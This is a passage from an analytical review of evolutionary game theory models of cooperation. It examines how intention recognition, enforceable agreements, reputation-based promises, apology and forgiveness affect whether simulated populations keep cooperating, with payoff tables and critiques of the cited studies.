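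In new games against randomly chosen moves, the agent identified the strategy correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It recognised always defect in 99.9 per cent of cases, always cooperate in 86 per cent and tit-for-tat in 82 per cent, but win-stay, lose-shift in only 58 per cent. The test was favourable because every partner used a strategy from the agent's library. The agent assigns a partner using any other strategy to the closest one it knows.

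The agent then chooses the move that earned the most against that strategy in the corpus. It cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner if it gives enough weight to later rounds. It cooperates with a win-stay, lose-shift partner unless exactly one of the two players defected in the previous round. It defects against a partner who always defects, since cooperation would gain nothing, and against one who always cooperates, since that partner never retaliates.

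### Exploiting the unconditional cooperator

The agent's first three moves are the same with every partner who cooperates. It cooperates in round one because it has no information, and in round two because it provisionally assumes the partner is a tit-for-tat player who might retaliate. After two cooperative moves from the partner, the agent's best guess is that the partner always cooperates, so it defects in round three, which tests the guess. Tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift players retaliate in round four, and the agent soon returns to cooperation. An unconditional cooperator does not retaliate, so the agent defects for the rest of the game.

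With b = 2, c = 1 and no mistakes, these moves give the following totals over ten rounds. Two players who cooperated in every round would get 10 each.

| Partner | Recogniser's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 18 | −6 |
| Always defect | −1 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 8 | 8 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 10 | 7 |
| Another recogniser | 9 | 9 |

A player who always defects would get 20 from the unconditional cooperator, so the recogniser gets nearly as much. In Frank's restaurant, the recogniser would be a manager who takes a little money early on, sees that the cook has not noticed, and keeps stealing.

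Han and colleagues simulated populations of 100 agents, split equally among always cooperate, always defect and one other strategy, and let the agents copy each other until only one strategy was left. The intention recogniser always won once b/c reached about 1.4, whereas tit-for-tat needed about 2.1. Win-stay, lose-shift never won at any value up to 2.4.

Han and colleagues then ran a larger contest with six strategies, adding a generous tit-for-tat that forgave a defection half the time. The contest began with 80 agents who always defected and 40 agents for each of the other five strategies. Recognisers always won. When the recognisers were removed, the defectors won, even though four of the five remaining strategies were cooperative to some degree. Han and colleagues conclude that recognisers act as a catalyst for cooperation.

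That description fits this mixture of strategies, since a population of recognisers cooperates in nine rounds out of ten and everyone ends up defecting without them. But removing one successful strategy does not show that cooperation depends on recognition in general, because a strategy that Han and colleagues did not include might also have stopped the defectors. The models also deduct nothing from agents' payoffs for the corpus or the computation, and such a deduction would matter when the competitors are as simple as tit-for-tat.

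Recognisers succeed partly because they exploit unconditional cooperators. In populations of tit-for-tat players, unconditional cooperators allow defectors to spread. Recognisers prevent this by earning 18 from each unconditional cooperator, which stops the cooperators from spreading. If the designer changed the decision rule so that recognisers cooperated with unconditional cooperators, each pair would earn close to 20 together instead of 12, but the group would lose its protection against defectors.

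The Bayesian network model weakens any defence of the exploitation as a harm to a few that keeps the whole group cooperative. Its recogniser prospers without setting out to exploit unconditional cooperators, as the population spends 68 or 91 per cent of the time with recognisers. The two models have different opponents and measure success differently, so this is not a direct comparison.

Intention recognition therefore does not by itself make an agent behave better, and calling it a moral capacity is misleading if the term implies that it does. Pereira and colleagues value it because it exposes free-riders, but the agent in the second model uses it to find someone on whom it can free-ride. Inferring what others will do is equally useful to an honest partner and a swindler, and the agent's decision rule determines which of the two it resembles. Recognition could still be a precondition of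 morality.

### When recognition leads to exploitation

Independent work supports this distinction. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2018), in *Functional Dynamics by Intention Recognition in Iterated Games*, define an intention as a function that gives a player's action for each action the other might take. A player who recognises the other's intention knows this whole function and can choose an action with the response in mind. They prove that this player is never worse off for it, provided that the other simply makes the best reply. The effect on the other player depends on the game.

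In one of their games, two players invest to compete for a resource worth 1. Each pays for its own investment and receives a share that depends on both investments. One player is stronger, meaning it gets more of the resource for the same investment. If its investments are 1.5 times as effective, the game's formulas give the following payoffs.

| Who recognises the other's intention | Stronger player's payoff | Weaker player's payoff |
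|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Only the stronger player | 0.375 | 0.0625 |
| Only the weaker player | 0.44 | 0.17 |

When a stronger and a weaker player compete, intention recognition can lead to exploitation or cooperation, depending on who has the ability. If the stronger player recognises how the weaker one will respond, it invests more, and the weaker player partly gives up. The stronger player gains very little, while the weaker one loses more than half its payoff. If the weaker player recognises how the stronger one will respond, it invests less, the competition eases and both gain. In a second game, between two companies that supply the same market, the company that recognises how the other will respond always gains at the other's expense.

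Recognition makes no difference in their prisoner's dilemma because players respond only to each other's current action, not to earlier rounds, and defection is always the best reply. Recognition does promote cooperation in the models of Han and colleagues, because some partners there reward cooperation and punish defection.

More information can be a disadvantage when both sides are learning. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2021), in *Exploitation by asymmetry of information reference in coevolutionary learning*, paired a player that considers both players' last moves with one that considers only the other's. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the better-informed player earned more. When both players adapted, some of the 10,000 starting points led to lasting exploitation, and in all of those cases the better-informed player was the one exploited. It had learned to be generous towards defection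 after defecting itself, and the other player took advantage of this.

This result does not apply to the donation game. It requires the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited to add up to more than those for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, but in the donation game both sums equal b − c. In this case, Fujimoto and Kaneko found that players who differed only in how far they considered their own last move ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Their result is still a reason not to assume that the agent with more information will come out ahead.

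### Bayesian tit-for-tat

Patra, Sengupta and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring to C or not to C*, study agents that infer a partner's strategy without starting from a list of known strategies. Each partner has two fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for after the other player has cooperated and one for after the other player has defected. The Bayesian player starts by treating all combinations of these probabilities as equally likely, updates its beliefs after every move, and picks the most probable combination.

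The agent can then use this estimate in different ways. Bayesian tit-for-tat adopts the partner's estimated probabilities as its own. If it estimates that the partner cooperates 80 per cent of the time after cooperation, it does the same. A less cooperative version might halve this figure to 40 per cent, and a generous one might halve the 20 per cent chance of defecting and so cooperate 90 per cent of the time.

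All three versions make the same inference, but they succeed under different conditions. When b/c is 2, the less cooperative version resists invasion by more rivals than the others. When b/c is 10, it loses most of this advantage and generosity becomes more successful. Patra and colleagues thus find in a single model that an agent's inference does not determine how it will treat its partner. The two recognisers of Han and colleagues together suggest the same.

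Copying has a drawback when two Bayesian players meet, because neither has a fixed strategy for the other to discover. Each first cooperates with probability one half, and early defections can lead both to expect more defection. Patra and colleagues roughly estimate that such a pair earns about half the payoff of mutual cooperation. The recogniser in the Bayesian network model avoids this by cooperating first and giving its partner the benefit of the doubt.

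Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games*, studied Bayesian tit-for-tat in a changing environment. Cooperation had a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10 while a shared resource was plentiful and 2 when it was depleted, and any defection in the plentiful state depleted it. Everyone defected at the start. Adding Bayesian tit-for-tat to eight simpler strategies increased cooperation and kept the resource plentiful more of the time. The size of the effect depended on how easily the resource recovered and, under one recovery rule, on how often Bayesian mutants appeared.

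None of the eight rivals played tit-for-tat or always cooperated in the plentiful state. Patra and colleagues left such strategies out to isolate what the Bayesian strategy contributes against more selfish opponents. They report that unconditional cooperators can invade a Bayesian population, because Bayesian players sometimes defect against each other, and that defectors could then follow. The finding therefore supports inference as one way out of general defection, but gives no reason to think inference is the only way, or would be the best one if ordinary reciprocators were available.

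### Prediction and concern

Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separate recognising a partner's behaviour from caring about the partner. Their agents predict what the partner will do, then score each possible move by (1 − λ) times their own expected payoff plus λ times the partner's. The weight λ ranges from 0, where an agent is purely selfish, to 1, where it considers only the partner.

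The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. If an agent looks one round ahead and is certain that its partner will cooperate, cooperation scores 3 whatever the value of λ, and defection scores 5(1 − λ). The agent therefore cooperates only if λ is greater than 0.4, however accurate its prediction.

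The simulation results are consistent with this reasoning. Letting selfish agents learn about their partners did not noticeably increase cooperation. Learning helped modestly when the agents' concern for others was close to the level at which cooperation replaces defection. Strong concern on both sides produced lasting cooperation. Planning further ahead also helped a great deal against tit-for-tat. This fits the behaviour of the corpus-based recogniser, which has no concern for anyone but still cooperates with partners who would retaliate.

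Albarracin and colleagues found that when concern is one-sided, the less concerned agent systematically exploits the other, much as the corpus-based recogniser exploits the unconditional cooperator. An agent could protect itself by making its concern depend on what it infers about its partner. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) describe such an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It infers what other agents value and weights their payoffs in proportion to its belief that they are cooperating in the same way. Because it works with values rather than a fixed list of moves, it can apply the same principle to new games.

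*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) suggests that such selective concern could evolve. Its agents act rationally on their own valuation of the game, which may include the other player's payoff, and they can tell how others value it. Evolution then favours agents who cooperate selectively with altruists, without being programmed to reciprocate. The model assumes that agents can recognise altruists, and the paper compares this ability to reading physical cues, language or reputation. This resembles the version of Frank's example in which honest people can identify each other without effort. Selfish agents who learned to imitate those signs would threaten cooperation in the same way.

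## When do commitments keep a group cooperating?

A swindler can give a friendly signal without risk, but may lose a lot by signing an agreement with a penalty clause. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han and colleagues test whether such agreements can sustain cooperation between players who meet only once, have no reputation and know nothing about each other. Tit-for-tat and the intention recognisers of the previous section would have no information to use in this setting.

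### Five ways to treat an agreement

Before the donation game begins, a player may propose that both cooperate. The proposer pays ε to arrange the agreement, such as a lawyer's fee. A partner who accepts and then defects owes the proposer δ in compensation. If the partner declines, the proposer refuses to play and both get nothing. The model has five strategies.

- **Proposers** offer an agreement, pay for it and cooperate if the partner accepts.
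- **Unconditional cooperators** never propose, but accept any offer and always cooperate.
- **Defectors** never propose, reject every offer and always defect.
- **Fake committers** accept an offer and then defect.
- **Commitment free-riders** accept an offer and keep to it, but defect if nobody makes one. They cooperate only when someone else pays for the arrangement.

The table shows what happens when a proposer meets each of them. The examples use b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4, as Han and colleagues do.

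| Partner | Proposer gets | Partner gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | b − c − ε/2 | b − c − ε/2 | 0.875 and 0.875 |
| Unconditional cooperator | b − c − ε | b − c | 0.75 and 1 |
| Defector | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Fake committer | δ − c − ε | b − δ | 2.75 and −2 |
| Commitment free-rider | b − c − ε | b − c | 0.75 and 1 |

When two proposers meet, only one pays the cost, so each pays half of it on average. Without a proposer, the players play an ordinary donation game, in which only unconditional cooperators cooperate.

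Once a partner accepts an agreement, cooperating yields b − c and defecting yields b − δ, so a selfish partner does better by cooperating whenever δ is greater than c. The proposer still has to recover the cost of arranging the agreement.

### When proposers win

In a large population, one strategy is risk-dominant over another if it earns more when each makes up half the population. Proposers meet this condition if a proposer earns more in total from playing one proposer and one rival than the rival earns from playing the same two opponents.

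- Against defectors, proposers need (b − c − ε/2) + 0 > 0 + 0, which means ε < 2(b − c).
- Against commitment free-riders, they need (b − c − ε/2) + (b − c − ε) > (b − c) + 0, which means ε < 2(b − c)/3.
- Against fake committers, they need (b − c − ε/2) + (δ − c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0, which means δ > c + 3ε/4.

The condition for commitment free-riders is stricter than the one for defectors, so meeting it satisfies both. At the standard payoffs, the arrangement must therefore cost less than 0.67. If it costs 0.25, the compensation must be more than 1.19.

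Proposers always do slightly worse than unconditional cooperators, who benefit from the agreements without giving up any payoff for them. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, one unconditional cooperator takes over a population of proposers with a probability of about 0.02, twice that of a neutral mutant. Each of the three defecting strategies can then take over with a probability of nearly 0.1, and proposers later displace them.

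Calculated from the example payoffs, the time shares are about 68 per cent for proposers, 14 for defectors, 11 for commitment free-riders, 5 for unconditional cooperators and 3 for fake committers. Without agreements, the whole population defects for more than 99.99 per cent of the time in the same game. Han and colleagues find that proposers lose their lead once ε passes the limit of 0.67. Commitment free-riders then become the most common strategy, followed by defectors.

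### How much compensation is enough?

The same calculation with other values of δ shows how quickly the benefit of a higher compensation runs out.

| Compensation δ | Share of time with all proposers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 1.5 | 56% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 8 | 70% |

Only fake committers pay compensation (δ). Once δ is high enough to stop them from spreading, raising it further doesn't affect the remaining threats, which are unconditional cooperators, commitment free-riders and defectors. According to Han and colleagues, a sufficient δ is roughly the arrangement cost plus the cost of cooperation, or 1.25 in the example. The table shows further gains until δ reaches about 2, where it cancels the whole benefit of cheating.

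In this model, very high compensation does no harm, because only players who accept an agreement and then break it have to pay it. It might do harm if honest players sometimes defected by mistake, but the model leaves out mistakes. Pereira and colleagues, however, later summarised the finding as requiring penalties that are high enough "but without being too high".

The model also assumes that cheats always pay compensation. If they pay only with probability p, the expected compensation is pδ, which must meet the condition. With δ = 4 and ε = 0.25, cheats must pay at least 30 per cent of the time. The model doesn't include the cost of the courts needed to make them pay, or any reason for people to support those courts.

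Commitment free-riders call for a different remedy. In an extended version of the model, proposers refuse to play with anyone who won't pay half the arrangement cost. The limit on ε then rises from 2(b − c)/3 to 2(b − c), or from 0.67 to 2 in the example, and the required compensation falls to c + ε/4. Sharing the cost is slightly worse when arrangements are almost free, because it deters some partners who would have cooperated.

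### Agreements compared with punishment

Punishment also lowers defectors' payoffs, but only after they defect and without their consent. In the usual model, a punisher cooperates and then gives up ε of its own payoff to reduce a defector's by δ. Han and colleagues find that when ε is about 0.05, punishment needs a δ of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as commitment does with a much smaller δ.

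One reason is how each strategy fares when it is rare. A single proposer among 99 defectors plays with nobody and gets 0, which is also what defectors get when they meet each other. A single punisher is exploited in every game and loses more by punishing, so it averages −1.05 per game. Each defector meets the punisher only once in 99 games, so even a penalty of 14 lowers a defector's average only to −0.12. Punishers therefore have to become fairly common before punishing is advantageous.

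Agreements also leave less room for abuse than punishment does. In some experiments, people punish cooperators, but under an agreement only those who accepted it can owe anything.

When agreements are costly to arrange and penalties are high, however, punishment produces more cooperation than agreements do, because punishers penalise commitment free-riders for defecting while proposers keep paying to arrange agreements. The survey by Pereira and colleagues omits this exception when it says that agreements work better than punishment despite their cost.

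### Proposing only when in doubt

People don't usually draw up a contract with a close friend. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) applies this idea to the commitment model. The agent first predicts whether its partner will cooperate. If its confidence in the prediction is above a threshold θ, it acts without an agreement, cooperating if it expects cooperation and defecting if it doesn't. If it is less confident, it proposes an agreement.

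In the model, an agent's confidence in its prediction is a number x drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the prediction is correct with probability rx, where r measures how well confidence tracks accuracy. The model doesn't include how the agent makes the prediction. With r = 1 and θ = 0.28, as in one of the paper's examples, the agent proposes an agreement in 28 per cent of its encounters and relies on its prediction in the other 72 per cent, where it is right 64 per cent of the time. Two such agents cooperate with each other about 74 per cent of the time, giving up some cooperation to save most of the arrangement costs.

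With b = 4 and c = 1, this agent is the most common strategy over a wide range of values of the threshold θ. It relies on poor predictions when θ is too low, which lets free-riders exploit it, and pays for unnecessary agreements when θ is too high. The best threshold falls as predictions become more accurate and agreements more expensive, but hardly depends on the compensation.

Intention recognition helps most when agreements are expensive or compensation is low, because commitment alone is weak in those conditions. A plain proposer pays for an agreement every time it meets a commitment free-rider. The recogniser often predicts that the free-rider will defect, so it defects too, and the free-rider loses its gains.

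The model favours the recogniser by assuming that prediction is free and that a plain proposer who meets a recogniser always pays for the agreement, because the recogniser is still deliberating. But the assumed predictions are poor. With r = 1, a prediction made with confidence 0.3 is right only 30 per cent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The strategy still succeeds, which suggests that even crude recognition can reduce the cost of commitment, as long as an agreement is available when the agent is unsure.

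### When free-riders are useful

Commitment free-riders can help proposers as well as harm them. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2017), in *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, call these free-riders acceptors and study them with a method that allows several strategies to coexist. The calculations above cannot detect a stable mixture of strategies because they assume that one strategy always takes over before the next mutant appears.

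The role of acceptors depends on when proposers pay. If proposers pay only after the partner has agreed, the population settles into a mix of proposers and acceptors, with a proposer share of 1 − (ε/2)/(b − c − ε/2). With b = 2, c = 1 and ε = 0.25, this share is 86 per cent. Acceptors do not help cooperation here, because two acceptors who meet have no agreement and defect. Removing acceptors from the model leaves a population of proposers who always cooperate.

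The result is different if proposers must give up ε before they know whether the other player will accept, as when someone spends weeks negotiating with a partner who then walks away. The share of proposers in the mixture is now 1 − ε/(b − c), or 75 per cent in the numerical example. When Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues remove the acceptors from this version, defectors take over.

The payoffs suggest why. A proposer among defectors loses 0.25 in every encounter, so proposers cannot spread there. When nobody proposes, acceptors behave like defectors and earn the same payoff, so they can become common by chance. The first proposers then have willing partners. If a is the acceptors' share of the population, a new proposer earns a(b − c) − ε on average, which is positive once a is above 25 per cent.

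This alliance breaks down in longer relationships. In repeated games averaging ten rounds, proposers pay once and benefit for many rounds, so they can usually resist defectors without acceptors' help. Acceptors then mostly reduce cooperation, partly by helping defectors succeed. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues conclude that a commitment system should accommodate acceptors only if agreements are short and proposers cannot find out beforehand who will join.

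### Agreements in larger groups

A proposer in a two-player game loses nothing by refusing to play with a defector, but in a public goods game, refusing because of one defector also means giving up everyone else's contributions. In *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts therefore have each proposer play only if at least F group members, including the proposer, commit. Many treaties have a similar rule. For example, the Kyoto Protocol could not come into force until at least 55 parties had ratified it.

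Let N now be the size of the group and r the factor that multiplies contributions. Proposers share the arrangement cost equally. Against defectors, they are risk-dominant when

ε ≤ c(r + F − N − 1) / (1/F + 1/(F + 1) + … + 1/N).

Since ε is positive, r + F must be greater than N + 1. In a group of five, F must be at least 3 if r = 4, at least 4 if r = 3, and 5 if r = 2. The less productive the common project, the more members have to commit. A proposer who would go ahead alone can never be risk-dominant over defectors, because r is smaller than N in a social dilemma.

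In the five-player example from the first section, with c = 1 and r = 3, if four players contribute, they get 1.4 each and the outsider gets 2.4. If only three contribute, they get 0.8 each and the two outsiders get 1.8 each. The contributors still gain, but the outsiders gain more, so others will copy them. A strict proposer therefore refuses to go ahead, forgoing a modest gain to stop outsiders from profiting more.

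A proposer who insists that all five members commit gets nothing when only four are willing, so the strictest rule is not always the best. In the simulations, an intermediate minimum number of commitments is often the most successful, and this number rises when agreements cost more or the project is less productive. It is four when the project's productivity (r) is 3 and the cost of an agreement (ε) is 0.25.

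Han and colleagues also let agreements last for several rounds and ask when proposers should stop tolerating members who committed but don't contribute. With r = 3, proposers can be lenient in agreements of fewer than ten rounds. In agreements of more than about 40 rounds, they do best to insist on as many actual contributors as they required at the start.

When someone declines to commit, a proposer can either walk away or go ahead and pay to restrict that person's access to the benefits. A fishing cooperative, for example, might restrict access by guarding its waters. *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, 2014) compares the two strategies and finds that restriction leads to more contributions, especially in large groups and when the common good is valuable.

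In the example, the four willing members each lose 1.4 if they walk away because of the one outsider, so they can give up much of that amount to restrict the outsider's benefit and still gain. To stop others from copying the outsider, however, they must reduce the outsider's payoff from 2.4 to less than their own remaining payoff. That may be impossible for goods such as clean air, in which case a minimum participation level is more practical.

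### Experiments with people

Behavioural experiments support part of this. Han and colleagues discuss two that used public goods games. Chen and Komorita (1994) let group members communicate and make agreements before playing. Contributions were high when the agreements were binding and low when they were not. Cherry and McEvoy (2013) asked for a deposit from players who made a commitment, and returned it only if they contributed. Contributions were substantial when the deposit was large enough.

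However, neither experiment tests the model's main prediction. Arranging an agreement cost the participants nothing, whereas in the model this cost largely determines whether proposers survive. Cherry and McEvoy's players also couldn't choose whether to propose an agreement, because the experimenters had set up the scheme. The two studies do support the simpler claim that a promise needs some form of backing.

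People can also limit their risk by committing a little at a time. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, let players make small commitments during the game so that nobody had to contribute far more than the rest. They found that the opportunity to commit can increase contributions. Their explanation is that most people will contribute if they believe others are contributing similar amounts. This kind of commitment works without compensation because a player who sees the others hold back can stop contributing.

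### Reputation instead of compensation

Most everyday promises, such as meeting a friend for coffee, carry no formal penalty if broken, but others may hear about it. *Words are not Wind* (Krellner and Han, 2025) models commitments that depend only on reputation. Han also contributed to the earlier work, so the paper is not independent support for it, but it removes that work's most demanding assumption, that someone enforces compensation.

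Two players meet and each decides whether to commit. An agreement exists only if both are willing. Both then pay an arrangement cost and play the game. Everyone else watches, thinking well of players who cooperate under an agreement and badly of those who defect under one, and ignoring whatever players do without an agreement.

A strategy combines a rule for committing (never, always, or only with partners who have a good reputation) with a rule for cooperating (never, always, or only under an agreement). The most interesting of the nine combinations is the careful upholder, which commits only with partners who have a good reputation and cooperates only under an agreement.

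Suppose b = 5.5, cooperating and arranging an agreement each reduce a player's payoff by 1, and observers misperceive an action 1 per cent of the time. About 99 per cent of observers then trust a player who keeps agreements, and about 1 per cent trust one who breaks them. Two careful upholders reach an agreement 98 per cent of the time and average 3.43 each. A player who breaks agreements gets 4.5 from each upholder it deceives, but upholders trust it so rarely that it averages about 0.04.

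Krellner and Han started their simulations with 100 agents who neither committed nor cooperated. In the standard setting, cooperation rose above 70 per cent in almost every case where the benefit exceeded the combined cost of cooperating and making the agreement. At the values above, careful upholders were by far the most common strategy. The population also included cooperators who were more trusting and a few fakers, who also checked reputations and looked for partners worth deceiving.

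Cooperation declined somewhat when the benefit was very large compared with the arrangement cost, although the 2013 model would lead one to expect more cooperation as agreements become cheaper. Upholders sometimes miss a good deal because they wrongly distrust an honest partner, and they lose more by this as the benefit grows. Agents that trust more readily then spread, and fakers exploit them. Krellner and Han suggest that spending extra on an agreement, for instance on an extravagant wedding, could be worthwhile, but their agents could not choose how much to spend.

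Judging only what players do under agreements also solves a problem with ordinary reputation systems. When a player refuses to help someone they distrust, observers who think well of that person may condemn the refusal. Reputations become less informative as such disagreements increase. In Krellner and Han's model, a player who distrusts someone can decline the agreement and defect without being judged.

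Keeping a group cooperating through commitments depends on everybody knowing which agreements exist. Krellner and Han assume in their model that all players observe every interaction and are never mistaken about whether there was an agreement. A promise made without witnesses would have no force in this model. They accept that cooperation may decline if either assumption fails, but they did not test by how much.

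### Is a priced contract a commitment?

The definition of commitment in *A commitment account of norm externalisation* fits these models well. It defines a commitment as a signal, given before the players act, that makes it relatively more profitable for the sender to do as announced and leads the receiver to expect it. In the paper's stag hunt, a player who has committed to the stag gets 0 or −1 for hunting hare instead, so the stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. Accepting an agreement in the 2013 model has the same effect, since it reduces the payoff for defecting from b to b − δ. In Krellner and Han's model, the loss of future partners replaces the compensation.

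The models also reproduce the benefits of commitments. *The Sense of Commitment in Human–Robot Interaction* argues that credible commitments keep people's behaviour predictable even when their desires change, which makes others willing to do things they otherwise would not, such as working now for pay later. A high enough penalty can have this effect.

The models leave out the fact that breaking a commitment wrongs somebody. At δ = 4, a proposer gets 2.75 from a partner who cheats and at most 0.875 from one who keeps the agreement, so it does better when cheated. This holds whenever δ is greater than b + ε/2, or 2.125 in the example. The compensation could be set lower, but the agreement would still let the partner choose between cooperating and paying compensation. People who have been promised something normally think they are owed the thing itself, and for Gilbert this entitlement is part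 of what a joint commitment is.

Krellner and Han write that promises create obligations and that their model includes both. In the model, the obligation consists of what observers will think of a player who defects. They add that the model does not apply directly to accounts of commitment such as Gilbert's, in which people can be jointly committed without having promised anything.

When players would lose nothing by breaking a commitment, those who respond only to compensation or reputation will defect, but a person who is committed in the philosophers' sense still has a reason to cooperate. Some people seem to behave this way. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that even in one-shot games, many people are happy to cooperate if the other player does too. It suggests that many people have evolved an ability to bind themselves to cooperate, provided they are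 confident enough that the other person will too.

None of the strategies in the 2013 model has this ability. Commitment free-riders keep every agreement they accept, but any selfish player would do the same if the compensation for breaking an agreement exceeded the cost of cooperating. The results therefore show that enforceable agreements can keep a population cooperating when the cost of arranging them is low enough, but not that the agents need a capacity for commitment beyond comparing two payoffs.

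## What do apology and forgiveness add when agreements fail?

Honest partners sometimes break an agreement by accident. Suppose two players agree to cooperate in every round of a game that lasts ten rounds on average, and a single defection ends the agreement. If each player has a 1 per cent chance of defecting by mistake in each round, the agreement survives to the end of the game 83 per cent of the time. If the chance is 10 per cent, it survives only 30 per cent of the time. The victim cannot tell whether a defection was a mistake or deliberate. Ending the agreement after every defection destroys many honest partnerships, but overlooking defections attracts cheats.

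In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues give the offender a third option of compensating the victim to continue the agreement.

### Revenge or apology

As in the one-round commitment model, a proposer pays ε to arrange an agreement, but now pays it only once for the whole game. A strategy consists of four choices:

- whether to propose agreements, only accept them, or refuse them
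- whether to cooperate or defect while an agreement is in force
- whether to always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or play its reverse when there is no agreement
- whether to apologise after defecting, by paying the victim an amount γ.

In the basic version, victims always forgive a paid apology and the agreement continues. If a defector does not apologise, they pay the compensation δ and the agreement ends. The parameter values are the same as in the one-round model (N = 100, b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25, δ = 4 and β = 0.1), with ω = 0.9 and noise of 1 or 10 per cent.

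Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues first modelled agreements without apologies. The most successful strategy proposed an agreement, kept to it, and always defected once it had ended. With 10 per cent noise, the population spent 38 per cent of the time with this strategy, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance and 11 per cent for defectors who refused all agreements. Cooperation reached about 60 per cent, more than without agreements, but fell as mistakes became more common. Proposers who stopped playing after a breach did worse than those who carried on and defected.

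Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call this revenge, but the name fits only partly, because the strategy defects whenever no agreement is in force, even if its own mistake ended the last one. Some of its success may therefore come from exploiting partners who would have kept cooperating.

Revenge is also harmful when both players are honest. The model's rules imply the following rates of cooperation between two honest proposers who always defect once an agreement has ended.

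| Noise | Without apology | With apology |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 99% |
| 10% | 40% | 90% |

Apologies cost such a pair very little, since each player receives about as much as it pays.

### How a cheap apology makes cheating pay

A cheat can use the same system by defecting in every round and apologising each time. The cheat then gets b − γ per round and its honest partner gets γ − c. Ignoring mistakes and the cost of the agreement, two honest players would get 10 each over ten rounds.

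| Apology γ | Cheat's total | Honest partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | −5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | −10 | 20 |

At γ = 0.5, the cheat saves the cost of cooperating (c = 1) and gives back only half of it by apologizing. In the simulations, such cheats take over when the apology costs less than c, and cooperation falls below the level reached with revenge and no forgiveness.

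The apology must cost slightly more than c to stop fake committers, because they avoid the arrangement cost. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues give the minimum as c + 3ε/4, the same as the minimum compensation in the one-round model. This formula includes the full arrangement cost in every round. If that cost is spread over ten rounds, as in the game, the minimum falls from 1.19 to about 1.02.

Above the minimum, honest proposers who apologise become the most successful strategy. They do best when γ is between c and δ (here 1 and 4) and, with 10 per cent noise, stay ahead until γ reaches about 7. Beyond that, honest players who never apologise take over again. At γ = 7, a player who never apologises collects 7 for each of its partner's mistakes and pays only 4 for its own. But it also loses the rest of the agreement, which explains why apologising can still be worthwhile when it costs somewhat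 more than the compensation.

The payment partly replaces intention recognition. With 10 per cent noise, an honest player pays for about one mistake in ten rounds, while a habitual cheat pays in nearly every round. At the right price, this makes cheating unprofitable, so the victim doesn't have to work out which kind of player it is facing.

In another version, agents choose how much to pay when they apologize and how much to demand before they forgive. Those who demand more than they would pay always do badly. Two of them could never settle a mistake, since each would reject the other's apology.

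Forgiveness can restore cooperation without an apology, though under narrower conditions. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues find that forgiving for nothing, which is what accepting a free apology amounts to, helps only when the benefit of cooperation is at least about three times its cost. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reports a similar result from an independent model in which players take turns. A forgiving strategy does very well there despite frequent mistakes, but exploiters defeat it if cooperation is not valuable enough or if they already dominate the population.

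In groups, the alternative to repairing a failed agreement is often to expel the defector. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues report in *Forgiveness as a mean to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* that cooperators in repeated public goods games prefer not to expel defectors, or to expel them only briefly, unless expulsion reduces payoffs very little and defectors provide no compensation.

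### Apology without an agreement

In *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, published two years before the model of revenge and apology, Han, Pereira and colleagues tested whether apology needs a prior agreement. Their apologiser cooperates, pays γ = 2 after a mistake, and ends the relationship if a partner defects without apologising. In one population, it also proposes an agreement, at a cost of 1, under which a partner who defects without apologising owes 2.5. The noise is 5 per cent, and b and c are again 2 and 1. The table gives each strategy's share of time.

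| Strategy | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Apologiser | 75% | 23% |
| Defects, never apologises, but accepts apologies | 6% | 48% |
| Defects and refuses agreements | 10% | 18% |
| Defects and apologises every time | 5% | 8% |
| Always cooperates | 4% | 0% |
| Cooperates but never apologises for mistakes | not included | 2% |

Without an agreement, a player who defects and never apologises loses only the partner. Han and colleagues calculate that apologisers can compete with such players only if b is more than six times c, and tit-for-tat already does well under those conditions. They also find that the best apology costs more with an agreement than without one, which they summarise as "commitments bring about sincerity".

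The contrast between the two populations depends heavily on how the model counts relationships that end early. A defector who never apologises gains almost 2 in the first round, after which the apologiser stops playing. The payoff formula averages this gain over fewer than two rounds, which gives the defector about 1.05 per round, slightly more than the 0.95 that two apologisers earn from each other. Averaged over all ten rounds, the gain would be about 0.2 per round, and a single defector would have no advantage in a population of apologisers. Han and colleagues' method suits a cheat who finds a new victim immediately, but not one who has to sit out the remaining rounds. Pereira and colleagues conclude in their survey that apology alone does not produce high levels of cooperation, but I would limit that claim to situations where cheats can easily move on to new partners.

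Apologies need some safeguard regardless of this calculation. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019), an overview of models in which guilt leads people to apologise, concludes that an apology must be hard to fake, costly, or both, because fake apologisers would otherwise exploit trusting partners. An agent whose remorse others could reliably detect might therefore be able to make a less costly apology.

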